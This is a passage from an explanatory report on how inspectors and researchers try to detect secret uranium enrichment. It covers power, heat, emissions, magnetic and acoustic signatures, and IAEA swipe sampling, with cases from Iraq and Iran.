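| Gaseous diffusion (Olander) | 2,500 | 1,340 kW |
| P-2 centrifuges at 200 watts each (Habib) | 350 | 190 kW |
| Centrifuges in general (Olander) | 100 | 54 kW |
| Centrifuges at 30 watts each (National Academies) | 53 | 28 kW |

The P-2 is a Pakistani machine that copies an early European design and performs about 5 SWU a year. The machines in the National Academies' estimate have about the same output but use much less power, at 53 kWh per SWU, which is close to what modern commercial plants use. The two estimates of electricity use per SWU differ by a factor of nearly seven, so anyone estimating a plant's capacity from its electricity bill would get a very uncertain answer.

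The amount of enrichment work can vary too. Kemp's figures run from 3,500 SWU, if operators leave most of the uranium-235 in the tails, to 7,000 SWU, if natural uranium is scarce. At 100 kWh per SWU, that is 40 to 80 kW. If a plant starts with uranium already enriched to 4.4% for reactor fuel, Habib's estimate falls to about 1,500 SWU, or 17 kW. But inspectors might notice if a state took this uranium from its declared stocks.

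A centrifuge plant that makes enough enriched uranium for ten bombs a year draws 300 kW, which the National Academies compared to the demand of many large commercial and industrial buildings. A large supermarket draws a few hundred kilowatts. Someone searching a national grid's records for a hidden hall would therefore find thousands of customers that use as much.

Even a one-bomb diffusion plant draws only 1.3 MW, which is no more than many factories use. Diffusion plants were conspicuous mainly because it made little sense to build them small, since compressors have to push the gas through more than a thousand stages. A commercial plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year draws about 285 MW if it uses diffusion, but only 11 MW if it uses centrifuges at 100 kWh per SWU.

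The United States built its first large diffusion plant, K-25, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. It was a U-shaped building with arms about half a mile long. Another plant at Oak Ridge used calutrons, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. Calutrons also used a great deal of electricity. Both methods leak much more uranium than centrifuges do. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) notes that Iraq built calutrons, though they were neither efficient nor economical, because the knowledge and technology were available.

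Electricity use is more informative at a plant that inspectors already know about. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) proposes an algorithm that tracks when an enrichment plant ships its product and how much power it used for each shipment. It learns the normal pattern during a period when nobody is diverting uranium, then raises an alarm if later shipments depart from that pattern. This requires data from the plant and a training period that inspectors can trust, and inspectors have neither for a hidden plant.

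### Heat and floor area

Almost all the electricity a plant uses turns into heat. Wood and colleagues estimated that a typical centrifuge plant uses 160 watts per square meter, about as much as an average food services building, while diffusion plants use 10,000. For centrifuge plants, the National Academies' figures work out to 30 watts per square meter and Habib's to 400. All three estimates are below the roughly 1,000 watts per square meter that the midday sun can deliver to a roof. Wood and colleagues considered it impossible to detect a centrifuge plant by infrared imaging.

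Diffusion plants are easier to detect by their heat. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, studied old heat images of the Portsmouth diffusion plant in Ohio from the American satellite Landsat-5. He concluded that, for most of the year and under clear skies, analysts could very likely tell whether a large diffusion plant was running. They might also notice the shutdown of a single building by comparing roof temperatures, but the data were too uncertain to be sure. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, also found that Landsat-5 could detect the warm roofs of large diffusion plants.

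Both studies were about checking that known plants had shut down under a treaty. Bernstein thought heat images could prompt an inspection or reduce the number of inspections needed, but he judged them too easy to counter to work alone, even for very large plants. The method's main targets were diffusion plants. Wood and colleagues counted two remaining in 2008, one in the United States and one in France, and both have since closed.

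A small heat source is also hard to see because satellite sensors average over a wide area. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) listed only two commercially available heat sensors in space, with resolutions of 120 and 90 meters. One pixel at 120 meters covers 14,400 square meters, so a 54 kW hall inside it adds an average of less than 4 watts per square meter to ground that already radiates about 400.

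Glaser and Niemeyer expected no sharper commercial heat sensors soon, but the British company Satellite Vu launched one, HotSat-1, in the summer of 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a Stanford team then combined heat images with ordinary satellite photographs and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. Reactors are much easier to detect this way than centrifuge halls, though. A sharper image keeps a hall's heat from blurring into the surroundings, but analysts still have to tell the hall apart from other buildings with similar heating, lighting and machinery.

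The building's size isn't distinctive either. Habib estimated that 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, enough for one bomb's worth a year, would need about 500 square meters, slightly more than a basketball court. The National Academies put it at about 1,000 square meters per SQ. With better machines, fewer are needed. The Urenco TC-12, a European model, performs about 40 SWU a year, so 4,700 SWU would take fewer than 120 of them.

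Satellite photographs are useful once analysts know where to look. Habib pointed out that one-meter-resolution images show the production areas at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment site, well enough to estimate the scale of enrichment there. Finding an unknown hall is harder. Glaser and Niemeyer noted that centrifuge plants need no cooling infrastructure, so there are no cooling towers to look for. The lack of cooling infrastructure also makes it easier to put a plant underground, as Iran did at Fordow.

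### Leaked gas

Very little UF6 escapes from a centrifuge plant. The gas has to stay at low pressure inside the machine, or it would condense on the rotor wall, unbalance the rotor and make it crash. Wood and colleagues put the maximum pressure at about a thousandth of an atmosphere and the gas in each machine at a few grams. Most of the pipes between the machines also run below atmospheric pressure, so if a seal fails, air leaks in and the UF6 stays inside. A broken pipe or the failure of many centrifuges at once could still release a significant amount.

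The 1999 IAEA study estimated that a centrifuge plant making 25 kg of HEU would release at most 1 gram of it a year, or less than 3 milligrams a day. The study also modeled a network of 26 air-sampling stations across a million square kilometers of the Middle East. The network would have a high probability of detecting reprocessing in areas with enough roads, electricity and people to support a hidden plant. It would detect centrifuge enrichment over only a tiny fraction of the region, even if the plant released the full gram. The National Academies thought such sampling could be practical for finding enrichment only over small areas, such as the Korean peninsula. Wood and colleagues estimated that the leaks could be detected from no more than a few kilometers away.

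### Looking for the plant that makes the gas

In his 2008 paper, Kemp suggested searching for the conversion plant that supplies UF6, the gas a centrifuge plant needs to operate. If inspectors track all the UF6 that a state declares or imports, the state has to buy the gas for a secret enrichment plant on the black market or make it in secret. Finding a secret conversion plant would therefore be strong evidence of a secret enrichment plant.

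Conversion plants also leak more. Their pipes carry UF6 above atmospheric pressure, so the gas escapes through small leaks, during maintenance and from residues on valves. It then reacts with water vapor in the air:

UF6 + 2H2O → UO2F2 + 4HF

Hydrogen fluoride (HF) reacts with almost anything it touches and soon disappears. Uranyl fluoride (UO2F2) is a solid that forms tiny airborne particles. The National Academies wrote in 2005 that UF6 quickly turns into uranium compounds that also occur naturally, so only particles of enriched or depleted uranium would usually stand out. Kemp argued instead that UO2F2 does not break down below 200°C and should survive in the open air, although he said experiments had to confirm this.

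The sensor would have to detect the UO2F2 molecule, not just uranium, because a conversion plant handles natural uranium, which has the same isotopes as the uranium in ordinary dust. Rain and gravity remove UO2F2 from the air within days or weeks, so it should not build up into a worldwide background as krypton-85 does.

Kemp calculated the releases from a plant that converts 12,500 kg of natural uranium a year, enough for one weapon if the enrichment plant leaves a lot of uranium-235 in the tails. Using the leakage rate of a 1960s American conversion plant, which lost about 0.24 grams of uranium per kilogram processed, he estimated a release of 3.8 kg of UF6 a year, or about 10 grams a day. This is more than 2,000 times the IAEA study's highest estimate for a centrifuge plant of the same output. Glaser and Niemeyer gave a lower ratio, 100 to 1,000.

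Kemp used HYSPLIT, an American model of how winds spread material through the air, to see how far the particles would travel. He simulated a steady release from the airport in Abilene, Texas, using weather records from January 2003. His published maps show fairly favorable conditions, since about 70% of his results were worse.

| Distance from the plant | UO2F2 in the air from routine leaks (µg per cubic meter) |
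|---|---|
| 200–400 km | 0.0000001 to 0.000000001 |
| 500–1,000 km | 0.000000001 or less |

At the highest concentration in the table, a cubic meter of air would still contain about 200 million molecules of UO2F2, but they would be hard to tell apart from everything else on the filter. City air typically carries about 100 µg of dust per cubic meter, so the UO2F2 would make up one part in a billion of the sample. If the dust contained as much uranium as average rock, it would hold about 2,000 times as much uranium as the plant's UO2F2. The search would be easier in clean country air, which has about 4 µg of dust per cubic meter, and harder in desert air, which can carry more than 1,000 µg.

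Kemp said the method might work if three assumptions held, none of which he had proved. One was that his leakage estimate was reasonable. It came from a single old plant, and he didn't know whether that plant had filtered its air. An inexperienced operator might leak more, but Glaser and Niemeyer noted that good filters could cut the releases by several orders of magnitude.

He also assumed that no other conversion plant in the region released UO2F2. This is plausible in a country without a declared nuclear industry, but many of the states that inspectors worry about have declared conversion plants, whose emissions could mask those of a hidden one.

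The remaining assumption was that someone could develop a sensitive enough test. Many laboratory methods can detect one part in a billion or less, but Kemp could not identify one certain to work for UO2F2 in such dilute and mixed samples. He suggested making the particles fluoresce under light, or using a laser to lift whole molecules off the filter for weighing. Ten years later, in the MIT News interview, he still hoped to develop a detector with his colleagues and called the required sensitivity "exceedingly high."

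Accidents would be much easier to detect. Kemp simulated a spill of 200 kg of UF6 and found concentrations of at least 0.001 µg per cubic meter 400 to 800 km away, thousands of times higher than from routine leaks. But inspectors cannot count on an accident. At the Sequoyah Fuels plant in Oklahoma, operators filled about 11,600 cylinders and lost the whole contents of one. A plant supplying one bomb's worth a year would fill about one cylinder a year, so at that rate it would have such an accident about once in 10,000 years. Beginners would probably have more accidents, and most American plants have had a cylinder accident at some point, so Kemp did not think the data could support a realistic estimate of the accident rate.

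### Magnetic fields and sound

The alternating current in a centrifuge motor produces a magnetic field. Habib calculated how far away a sensor could detect the combined field of 1,000 P-2 centrifuges. A P-2 rotor turns about 1,000 times a second, and Habib assumed that the motor current alternates 4,000 times a second (4 kHz). The wavelength at that frequency is about 75 km. A sensor within a few kilometers of the plant is much closer than one wavelength, so the field weakens with the cube of the distance, falling to an eighth when the distance doubles.

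Habib tested the model on a small computer fan. The measured field fell as the 2.9th power of distance, close to the predicted third power, and its strength implied that the motor had about 600 turns of wire. Habib then took the motor apart and counted between 550 and 650 turns.

The motors in a centrifuge hall do not run in step, so their fields partly cancel out. If the timing is random, 1,000 motors produce a field only about 32 times as strong as one motor. Most of the natural noise at these frequencies comes from lightning hundreds or thousands of kilometers away. Using noise measurements from Colorado and California, Habib estimated that a sensor could detect 1,000 unshielded motors from 1 to 2 km away. A sensor could detect 10,000 from about 1.4 to 3 km away. Ten times as many motors produce a field about 3.2 times as strong, but the field weakens so steeply with distance that the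 range grows by only about half.

These ranges are probably too long. The noise measurements came from places away from power lines and factories, and many ordinary factories also have motors running at unusual frequencies. Centrifuges also have metal casings. Habib found that an aluminum casing around the motor would cut the range for 1,000 machines to 150 meters at best, and a thick one to less than 10 meters. Habib concluded that long-range detection was impossible.

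Habib also looked for signs of centrifuges in the power lines. Centrifuge motors need a frequency converter, which raises the frequency of the grid current and may send electrical noise back into the grid. Habib ran a small motor at 400 cycles a second through a converter and measured the power line about 60 cm away. The measurement showed no clear signal at 400 cycles a second, only more noise across a wide range of frequencies, which an ordinary factory's converter might also produce.

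The idea does not seem to have gone much further. Alexander Glaser, a nuclear expert at Princeton, advised Habib on the power-line experiment, but his 2021 survey with Niemeyer of ways to monitor nuclear sites remotely does not include electromagnetic detection.

American intelligence tried listening for centrifuges. *Nuclear Sleuthing* (Cusmariu, 2006), an article in an internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), explained how this might work. The NSA analyzed the soundtrack of a film that Russia had allowed someone to shoot inside its enrichment plant at Novouralsk. The soundtrack had a strong tone at 1,398 cycles a second and a weaker one at exactly twice that frequency. The lower tone corresponds to a rotor turning about 84,000 times a minute. Centrifuges have to spin at a very steady speed, so a tone that stayed constant for several minutes would be a reasonable clue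 that they were running.

The NSA wrote software to search for the steady tones of centrifuges in the background of intercepted phone calls. The caller would have to be in or near the centrifuge hall, and Cusmariu compared the task to finding a needle in a haystack. Other machines also make steady sounds, and several in the Novouralsk recording made it hard to identify the centrifuges with certainty. By March 2006 the search had produced "no convincing evidence." Cusmariu wanted recordings from every known enrichment plant to reduce false alarms. The Intercept published Cusmariu's article in 2018, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

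### What more research could add

Machine learning could help with the volume of satellite images. Stanford HAI estimated in 2024 that commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometers a day in high resolution, while one analyst can review only about 100. Software can already find ships, aircraft and railcars, but Stanford HAI knew of no automatic way to tell whether a site was making nuclear weapons. The clues to weapons work are subtle and vary from one plant to another, and governments often try to hide them.

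The software also needs examples to learn from. Glaser and Niemeyer raised this problem for nuclear warhead storage sites, which are few and share no obvious visual features, and it applies to centrifuge halls too. In *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) thought that better commercial images might strengthen the IAEA's search, but that the plants' weak physical signatures would limit any kind of remote sensing.

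Uranium mines are a more promising target for software because they can leave large piles of waste. Glaser and Niemeyer described a study that began with satellite images of the waste piles at Pyongsan, North Korea's only known uranium mine. The images recorded light in many narrow wavelength bands, which can reveal what a surface contains. An algorithm searched the rest of the country for piles with a similar pattern. Like Kemp's proposal, this method targets an earlier step in making bomb material. It would miss mines that dissolve the uranium underground and pump it up, since these leave no waste piles.

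Kemp reviewed the field in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) and found that nobody had deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear programs through traces in the environment. He attributed this to high costs, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about how large the traces would be. He thought research could improve the chances of finding hidden programs, but that long-term verification of nuclear agreements would have to rely on other methods because states can take countermeasures.

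In 2021, the National Academies committee called for better estimates of what plants release, and for experiments on how temperature, humidity and sunlight change those substances, which would help settle whether UO2F2 lasts in the air. It also called for measurements of normal background levels in different regions, and for field tests to show what large-scale sampling would cost and where it would fail. Better wind models could also help narrow down where a substance came from by combining results from many sampling sites, including those that detect nothing.

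Kemp and the committee agree that research would help. Kemp's warning about countermeasures applies mainly to states that expect the search, such as those that have signed an agreement and plan to cheat, since they know what inspectors will look for. A state in the early years of a program, with inexperienced staff and poor filters, may still leak enough for a better detector to find.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which funds most of this work in the United States, named the detection of uranium conversion and enrichment among its top research priorities in 2020. But the program that covers remote detection and data science received only $38 million that year, out of about $543 million for nuclear monitoring and verification. The program's spending on data science had grown by about half since 2017.

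Most recent research on detecting enrichment has focused on centrifuges. The committee urged the NNSA to study other enrichment methods as well, including laser isotope separation.

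## Swipe sampling: what dust on a surface reveals

Although centrifuge plants are hard to see from outside, they are difficult to keep clean. When operators change a cylinder or open a pipe, a little UF6 can escape, react with moisture in the air and settle as dust. Filters reduce these releases, but the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no industrial process can prevent every trace from escaping. IAEA inspectors collect this dust on cotton cloths.

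Inspectors can also sample soil, water and plants, but the dust that reaches these is much more dilute. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) explains that the agency concentrated on swipes because its inspectors could already enter the buildings. A cloth is also easier to ship than a kilogram of soil, and inspectors can wipe the same spot several times to get duplicates.

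### From the cloth to the laboratory

Staff at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, pack the sampling kits in a clean room. A basic kit holds six cotton cloths, each 10 cm square, with clean gloves, labels, a data sheet and two sizes of bag (Fedchenko 2015, *The New Nuclear Forensics*). Staff test the cloths beforehand to make sure they carry no uranium or plutonium.

Inspectors work in pairs. Before they enter a site, they swipe themselves so that analysts can later recognize any particles they brought with them. One inspector touches only the cloths and the surfaces, while the other handles the bags and takes notes. They double-bag each cloth and keep the samples under their own control until shipment. They also wear protective clothing to avoid contaminating the samples, which sometimes alarms people at the site.

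At Seibersdorf, staff replace the name of the country and site with a code number. They screen the sample without opening the bag, measuring its gamma rays for up to 24 hours to identify radioactive substances. X-ray fluorescence, which makes atoms emit X-rays characteristic of their element, can detect less than a microgram of uranium. Staff use the results to identify samples with enough material to contaminate a clean laboratory and to choose which methods to use next. Analysts usually measure two of the six cloths and keep the other four in case somebody disputes the result.

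The coded samples then go to the IAEA's own analysts and to partner laboratories, of which there were 24 in 11 countries by 2021. The IAEA includes control samples, some clean and some containing a known amount of uranium or plutonium, without telling the laboratories which they are. The results show how often a laboratory finds something that isn't there or misses something that is. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* reports that about 15,000 samples had been collected by 2021, from more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

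### Measuring the whole cloth or single particles

In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole cloth and add a known amount of a rare isotope as a tracer. They separate the uranium and plutonium and heat each on a metal filament until some of the atoms leave as ions. A magnet bends the paths of light ions more than those of heavy ones, so detectors can count each isotope separately. Because the chemists know how much tracer they added, they can calculate how much uranium or plutonium was on the cloth.

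Bulk analysis gives only an average, which can hide the most important particle. Suppose a cloth from a plant that makes reactor fuel carries one microgram of uranium at 4% enrichment, plus a single particle at 90%. A particle one micrometer across contains about 5 trillionths of a gram of uranium, so it would raise the average from 4% to only 4.0004%, a change too small to notice.

Particle analysis avoids this problem. Analysts move dust from the cloth to a flat disc and scan it with a beam of ions that knocks uranium atoms out of the surface. A mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by weight and produces one image for uranium-235 and another for uranium-238. Each bright spot is a particle, and comparing its brightness in the two images gives its enrichment. This method, secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS), can cover several thousand particles in one automated run.

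The more ions the mass spectrometer counts, the more precisely it measures a particle. With 100 ions of uranium-235 the uncertainty is about 10%, so a particle of natural uranium, which is 0.72% uranium-235, could appear as anything from 0.65% to 0.79%. With 10,000 ions the uncertainty is about 1%. Analysts must also watch for molecules that can be mistaken for an isotope, such as a uranium-235 atom with a hydrogen atom attached, which weighs almost exactly as much as a uranium-236 atom.

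The older technique is slower. Analysts put the particles in a reactor next to a plastic film, and the uranium-235 atoms that split leave tracks in the film. The tracks show which particles contain the most uranium-235, and the analysts pick those out by hand and measure them one at a time.

The Office of Technology Assessment described particle analysis as the more sensitive method, while the IAEA describes bulk analysis that way, but they seem to mean different things by "sensitive." Bulk analysis can detect a smaller total amount of plutonium or uranium on a cloth because it collects every atom. Particle analysis is better at finding one odd particle among thousands of ordinary ones. The IAEA always does particle analysis and often adds bulk analysis of a second cloth. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016) gives a detection limit below one trillionth of a gram.

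### What the uranium isotopes show

| Isotope | Share of natural uranium | What analysts learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-238 | 99.3% | The reference for the other isotopes |
| Uranium-235 | 0.72% | How far somebody enriched or depleted the uranium |
| Uranium-234 | about 0.005% | What kind of process enriched it |
| Uranium-236 | practically none | Whether the uranium has been in a reactor |

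The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 gives the enrichment level. A plant that makes 5% fuel from natural uranium should have dust ranging from perhaps 0.2 or 0.3% uranium-235, from its tails, to 5%, from its product, so a particle at 20% is inconsistent with that operation. Depleted particles can be just as informative, because depleted uranium is left over from enrichment and does not occur naturally in ore.

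Uranium-234 helps identify the enrichment method. Centrifuges and gaseous diffusion concentrate uranium-234 along with uranium-235, since both are lighter than uranium-238. Calutrons and laser methods can pick out uranium-235 alone, so their product contains more uranium-235 but less uranium-234 than the feed.

Uranium-236 forms when a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron without splitting, which happens in about one in seven absorptions in an ordinary reactor. Finding it in enriched uranium means at least some of the feed came from used reactor fuel. A state that reports no reprocessing and no imports of such uranium would have to explain where it came from.

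None of these ratios identifies a country by itself. Analysts establish origin by comparison, for example by checking whether the mix of isotopes in a group of particles matches material from a known plant. They therefore need a sample from that plant, which its owner may not want to provide.

### Plutonium, and how to tell its age

Plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240 when it absorbs a neutron without splitting, so the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the higher the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. When a plant dissolves a batch of fuel, the plutonium it extracts and the traces it leaves in the waste should have the same isotopic mix.

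Plutonium also contains a clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so whatever is there later has built up since the last separation. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each plutonium-241 atom, the time since separation is approximately

t = 20.7 × ln(1 + R) years.

A ratio of 0.10, for example, means about two years. The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which is too slow to matter over such periods.

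IAEA inspectors used both methods in North Korea in 1992. In its first report to the agency, the government had declared a single experiment in March 1990 that separated about 90 grams of plutonium. It gave inspectors samples of the plutonium and of the waste. The ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 reportedly differed between the two samples by 0.5 to 1%, which meant they came from different fuel. Inspectors also swiped the gloveboxes (sealed cabinets that operators reach into through built-in gloves) at the end of the process line. According to Fedchenko, the americium in the particles pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and possibly in early 1992.

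It mattered that the laboratories could measure particles separately. Dissolving a cloth with dust from several campaigns would have given one blended age, which could have looked like a single campaign. But the ages did not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated each time, so that remained an open question.

Uranium particles are much harder to date. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years. In ten years, only a few thousand thorium atoms would form in a one-micrometer particle of 90% enriched uranium, which contains more than ten billion atoms. In a particle of reactor-grade uranium, about a hundred would form. Laboratories can date larger pieces of uranium this way, but they usually need evidence from outside the particle to date dust.

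### Iraq: from hostages' clothes to a routine method

The first traces from Iraq's secret program reached Western laboratories on hostages' clothing. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq held several hundred Western hostages, many of them at important military sites to deter bombing. Some were at Al Tuwaitha, the nuclear center outside Baghdad, where the IAEA visited only a few of about 100 buildings. Others were at Al Tarmiya, an undeclared site that puzzled intelligence analysts. Missile specialists thought it was for missiles, chemical weapons specialists thought it was for chemical weapons, and nuclear specialists suspected centrifuges.

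When Iraq released the hostages in December, their governments collected their clothes for analysis. Laboratories found particles that contained more uranium-235 but less uranium-234 than natural uranium. That ruled out centrifuges and diffusion and left calutrons or lasers. American intelligence also had a sample from Al Tuwaitha with only about 0.06% uranium-235, while commercial plants rarely deplete uranium below about 0.2% because doing so costs too much.

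The findings had little immediate effect. American agencies did not share them widely, and the IAEA did not learn of them for some time. Many experts also considered calutrons obsolete. Some changed their minds after satellite images showed Iraqis removing metal discs about 4 meters across from bombed sites. John Googin, an Oak Ridge scientist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, recognized the discs as calutron magnets. Inspectors confirmed the program in the summer of 1991.

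The IAEA's first swipes in Iraq were less successful because inspectors contaminated them. Many of the inspectors worked at American nuclear weapons laboratories and had carried particles of highly enriched uranium to Iraq with them. In May 1991, American inspectors were among those collecting dust at Al Tuwaitha, and an American laboratory found particles of 93% enriched uranium in the samples. It later found highly enriched uranium in samples from Ash Sharqat, an unfinished plant that had never held nuclear material. Iraq had truthfully said that it had reached no more than 17% enrichment in gram quantities and 45% in milligrams, but the particles made it seem to be lying.

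Other swipe results proved correct. Analysts found very small amounts of undeclared plutonium. They also found uranium from three ore deposits, one of them at an Iraqi phosphate mine that produced uranium as a by-product. Swipes also helped inspectors disprove Iraq's explanations for the equipment it had not removed.

The IAEA therefore had a very sensitive method that it could not yet trust. As part of its Programme 93+2 reform, it ran field trials in cooperating countries and wrote the procedures for kits, paired inspectors and control swipes. Its Board of Governors approved environmental sampling in 1995, and inspectors began using it routinely in January 1996.

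Mistakes still happened under the new procedures. In early 2003, samples from an Iraqi factory that had once machined metal for the nuclear program contained uranium enriched to 2.6%. Iraq had bought 1,767 kg of such uranium from Italy in 1982, and the IAEA was keeping it under control at a store near Al Tuwaitha. If some of it had reached the factory, Iraq had broken the rules while the United States was threatening to invade. Photographs from the sampling showed one inspector in a purple sweater that he had also worn at the store the day before. The IAEA tested the sweater and found many of the same particles on it.

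The inspectors resolved that case because they had photographs, knew where else in Iraq such uranium existed and could still examine the sweater. Otherwise, a false result could have become an argument for war.

Inspectors in Iraq also sampled rivers, which did not require them to choose the right building. In late 1992 they took water, sediment and filter samples at 52 places along Iraq's rivers, and they returned to about 15 of these places twice a year until 1998. The tests were sensitive enough to detect radioactive substances from hospital treatments and fallout from the Chernobyl accident, so Fedchenko considers the results strong evidence that no hidden reactor or reprocessing plant was running. The tests were little help in finding plants that handled only natural uranium, because rivers already contain it.

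### Natanz and Kalaye Electric, 2003

In February 2003, Iran told the IAEA that it was building two centrifuge plants at Natanz, whose existence had become public the year before. It said it had developed the centrifuges on its own from published information and had never tested them with uranium. If so, it had not yet broken its safeguards agreement, which at the time did not require it to declare a plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

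Inspectors swiped the smaller plant at Natanz several times between March and May, before any UF6 had gone into its machines, so the samples should have contained no enriched uranium. On 11 June, the IAEA told Iran that dust from the plant's chemical traps, which catch stray gas, contained highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2003).

The other site was a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran said it had made only centrifuge parts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes how inspectors gained access in stages. In March, Iranian officials refused to open one building, saying it was a storeroom and they had no keys. In May, the head of the IAEA repeated the agency's request to take samples. Inspectors took them between 9 and 12 August and noticed that Iran had substantially altered the premises since their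 earlier visits. The swipes still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared.

Over the following year, the agency found particles of natural uranium, low-enriched uranium and uranium enriched to as much as 70%. Most of the highly enriched particles were enriched to either 32–38% or 50–60%. Many contained unusually high amounts of uranium-236, so the uranium had probably come from used reactor fuel. Iran might have enriched it, bought it, or bought equipment that somebody else had used to enrich it.

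In August 2003, Iran said that the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. This contradicted its earlier statement that the program was entirely its own, but the explanation was plausible because used centrifuge parts can carry dust from their previous plant.

The IAEA tested Iran's explanation by sampling the centrifuge parts. If Iran was right, the imported parts should carry the highly enriched particles, and parts made in Iran should not, unless they had touched imported ones. Iran listed its imported and domestic parts and identified the batches it believed were contaminated. In October, inspectors swiped all the main types of part, together with manufacturing equipment. They also had to establish where the centrifuges from Kalaye Electric were, because Iran first said it had scrapped them and then presented them at the end of the month. In January 2004, inspectors took samples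 at military workshops that made centrifuge parts (IAEA, 2004).

The remaining step was to compare the particles with the supposed source. Iran had named Pakistan as a supplier, and Pakistan eventually agreed to hand over centrifuge parts, which reached the IAEA in May 2005. The agency analyzed them and concluded that most of the contamination was probably of Pakistani origin. That left some particles unexplained, but the result strongly supported Iran's account because Iran did not control the comparison.

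The particles therefore showed that Iran's declaration was incomplete, but not that Iran had made highly enriched uranium, which was the most alarming interpretation when the laboratory first found them. To explain the particles, Iran had to admit that it had foreign suppliers. In October 2003, it also admitted that it had tested centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye Electric between 1999 and 2002, reaching an enrichment of 1.2%. The tests used 1.9 kg of imported gas that Iran had previously said was lost through leaking valves.

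Other evidence contributed to that admission. The agency's centrifuge experts had argued for months that no one could have reached Iran's stage of development without testing machines with gas. In July 2003, analysts had also found depleted uranium tetrafluoride in waste samples, although Iran had said it had never made the compound. In August, Iran admitted making it.

### Turquzabad

Turquzabad, in Tehran, was a harder case because there was no declared plant and little left to inspect. In September 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly described a warehouse there as a secret store for nuclear equipment and material. IAEA inspectors took samples in February 2019, after Iran removed containers from the site.

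Later that year, the agency reported that the samples, taken at a place Iran had not declared, contained processed particles of natural uranium. The particles had the same mix of isotopes as ore, so analysts had to rely on other signs of processing, such as a chemical composition that does not occur in nature. Further work found particles of low-enriched uranium, with traces of uranium-236, and particles of slightly depleted uranium. These were similar to particles that the IAEA had previously traced to imported centrifuge parts.

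This pattern fits a warehouse that had held processed uranium and contaminated equipment, but it doesn't show that anybody enriched uranium there. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the particles when they had arrived, what the containers had held or where the containers had gone. Iran denied that the site had any nuclear role and later suggested that outsiders might have planted the uranium, an explanation that the IAEA did not consider technically credible. In 2022, the agency concluded that some containers had left the site intact in 2018 and said that it did not know where they were.

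At Kalaye Electric, the IAEA could compare the dust with machines, parts and the notebooks of the man who had run the research. At Turquzabad, it had only the dust and an account it did not believe. The Turquzabad visit depended on the wider access Iran allowed under its Additional Protocol, which it applied from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA (2023).

### Fordow, 2023

Inspectors regularly visited Fordow, a declared plant, so they were looking for a departure from what Iran had reported. In November 2022, Iran began using two connected groups of centrifuges there to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. During an unannounced visit on 21 January 2023, inspectors saw that the centrifuges were connected in a substantially different way from what Iran had declared. Iran said it had made the change on 16 January, after the previous unannounced visit that day.

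On 22 January, inspectors took swipe samples where operators draw off the enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reported that the samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to the 90% usually associated with weapons. Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have happened when it began making 60% enriched uranium or when it replaced a feed cylinder.

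Such fluctuations are physically possible. When less gas flows through a group of centrifuges, each machine separates it more thoroughly, so the enrichment can rise for a short time. The IAEA therefore had to decide whether Iran had collected uranium above 60% or had made a little of it by accident.

On 26 February, inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected the product since November and found that the uranium in it was still enriched to no more than 60%. This was evidence against a large quantity of more highly enriched uranium, but the sample could have missed a small one. If 1% of the uranium in the cylinder had been at 83.7%, the average would have risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The sample also could not show whether Iran had sent some of the product elsewhere.

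The agency then checked Iran's operating data against its own measurements. On 30 March it wrote that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The IAEA (2023) later reported that it had also found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium above 60%, but that it could not confirm that nothing was missing until it had done its annual inventory of the plant, which it carried out around the beginning of May.

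The wording fell short of confirming Iran's account. Still, the case shows what swipes add at a declared plant. Cameras and visits record what is there at the time, while dust can preserve evidence of an event that lasted an hour between two visits. The dust had no date, though, so the agency needed operating records to judge whether the event had been brief.

### How long the answer takes

Speed matters most at a plant that could make weapon-grade uranium. The IAEA aims to detect undeclared production of highly enriched uranium within a month, but in 2013 sampling results typically took many months, according to *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches* (Boyer, Anheier and colleagues, 2013). The agency was faster in the Iranian cases.

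| Samples | Taken | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz pilot plant | March–May 2003 | By 11 June 2003 |
| Kalaye Electric | 9–12 August 2003 | By 16 September 2003, about five weeks later |
| Centrifuges and parts in Iran | October 2003 | Not expected before December 2003 |
| Fordow | 22 January 2023 | By 20 February 2023, within about four weeks |

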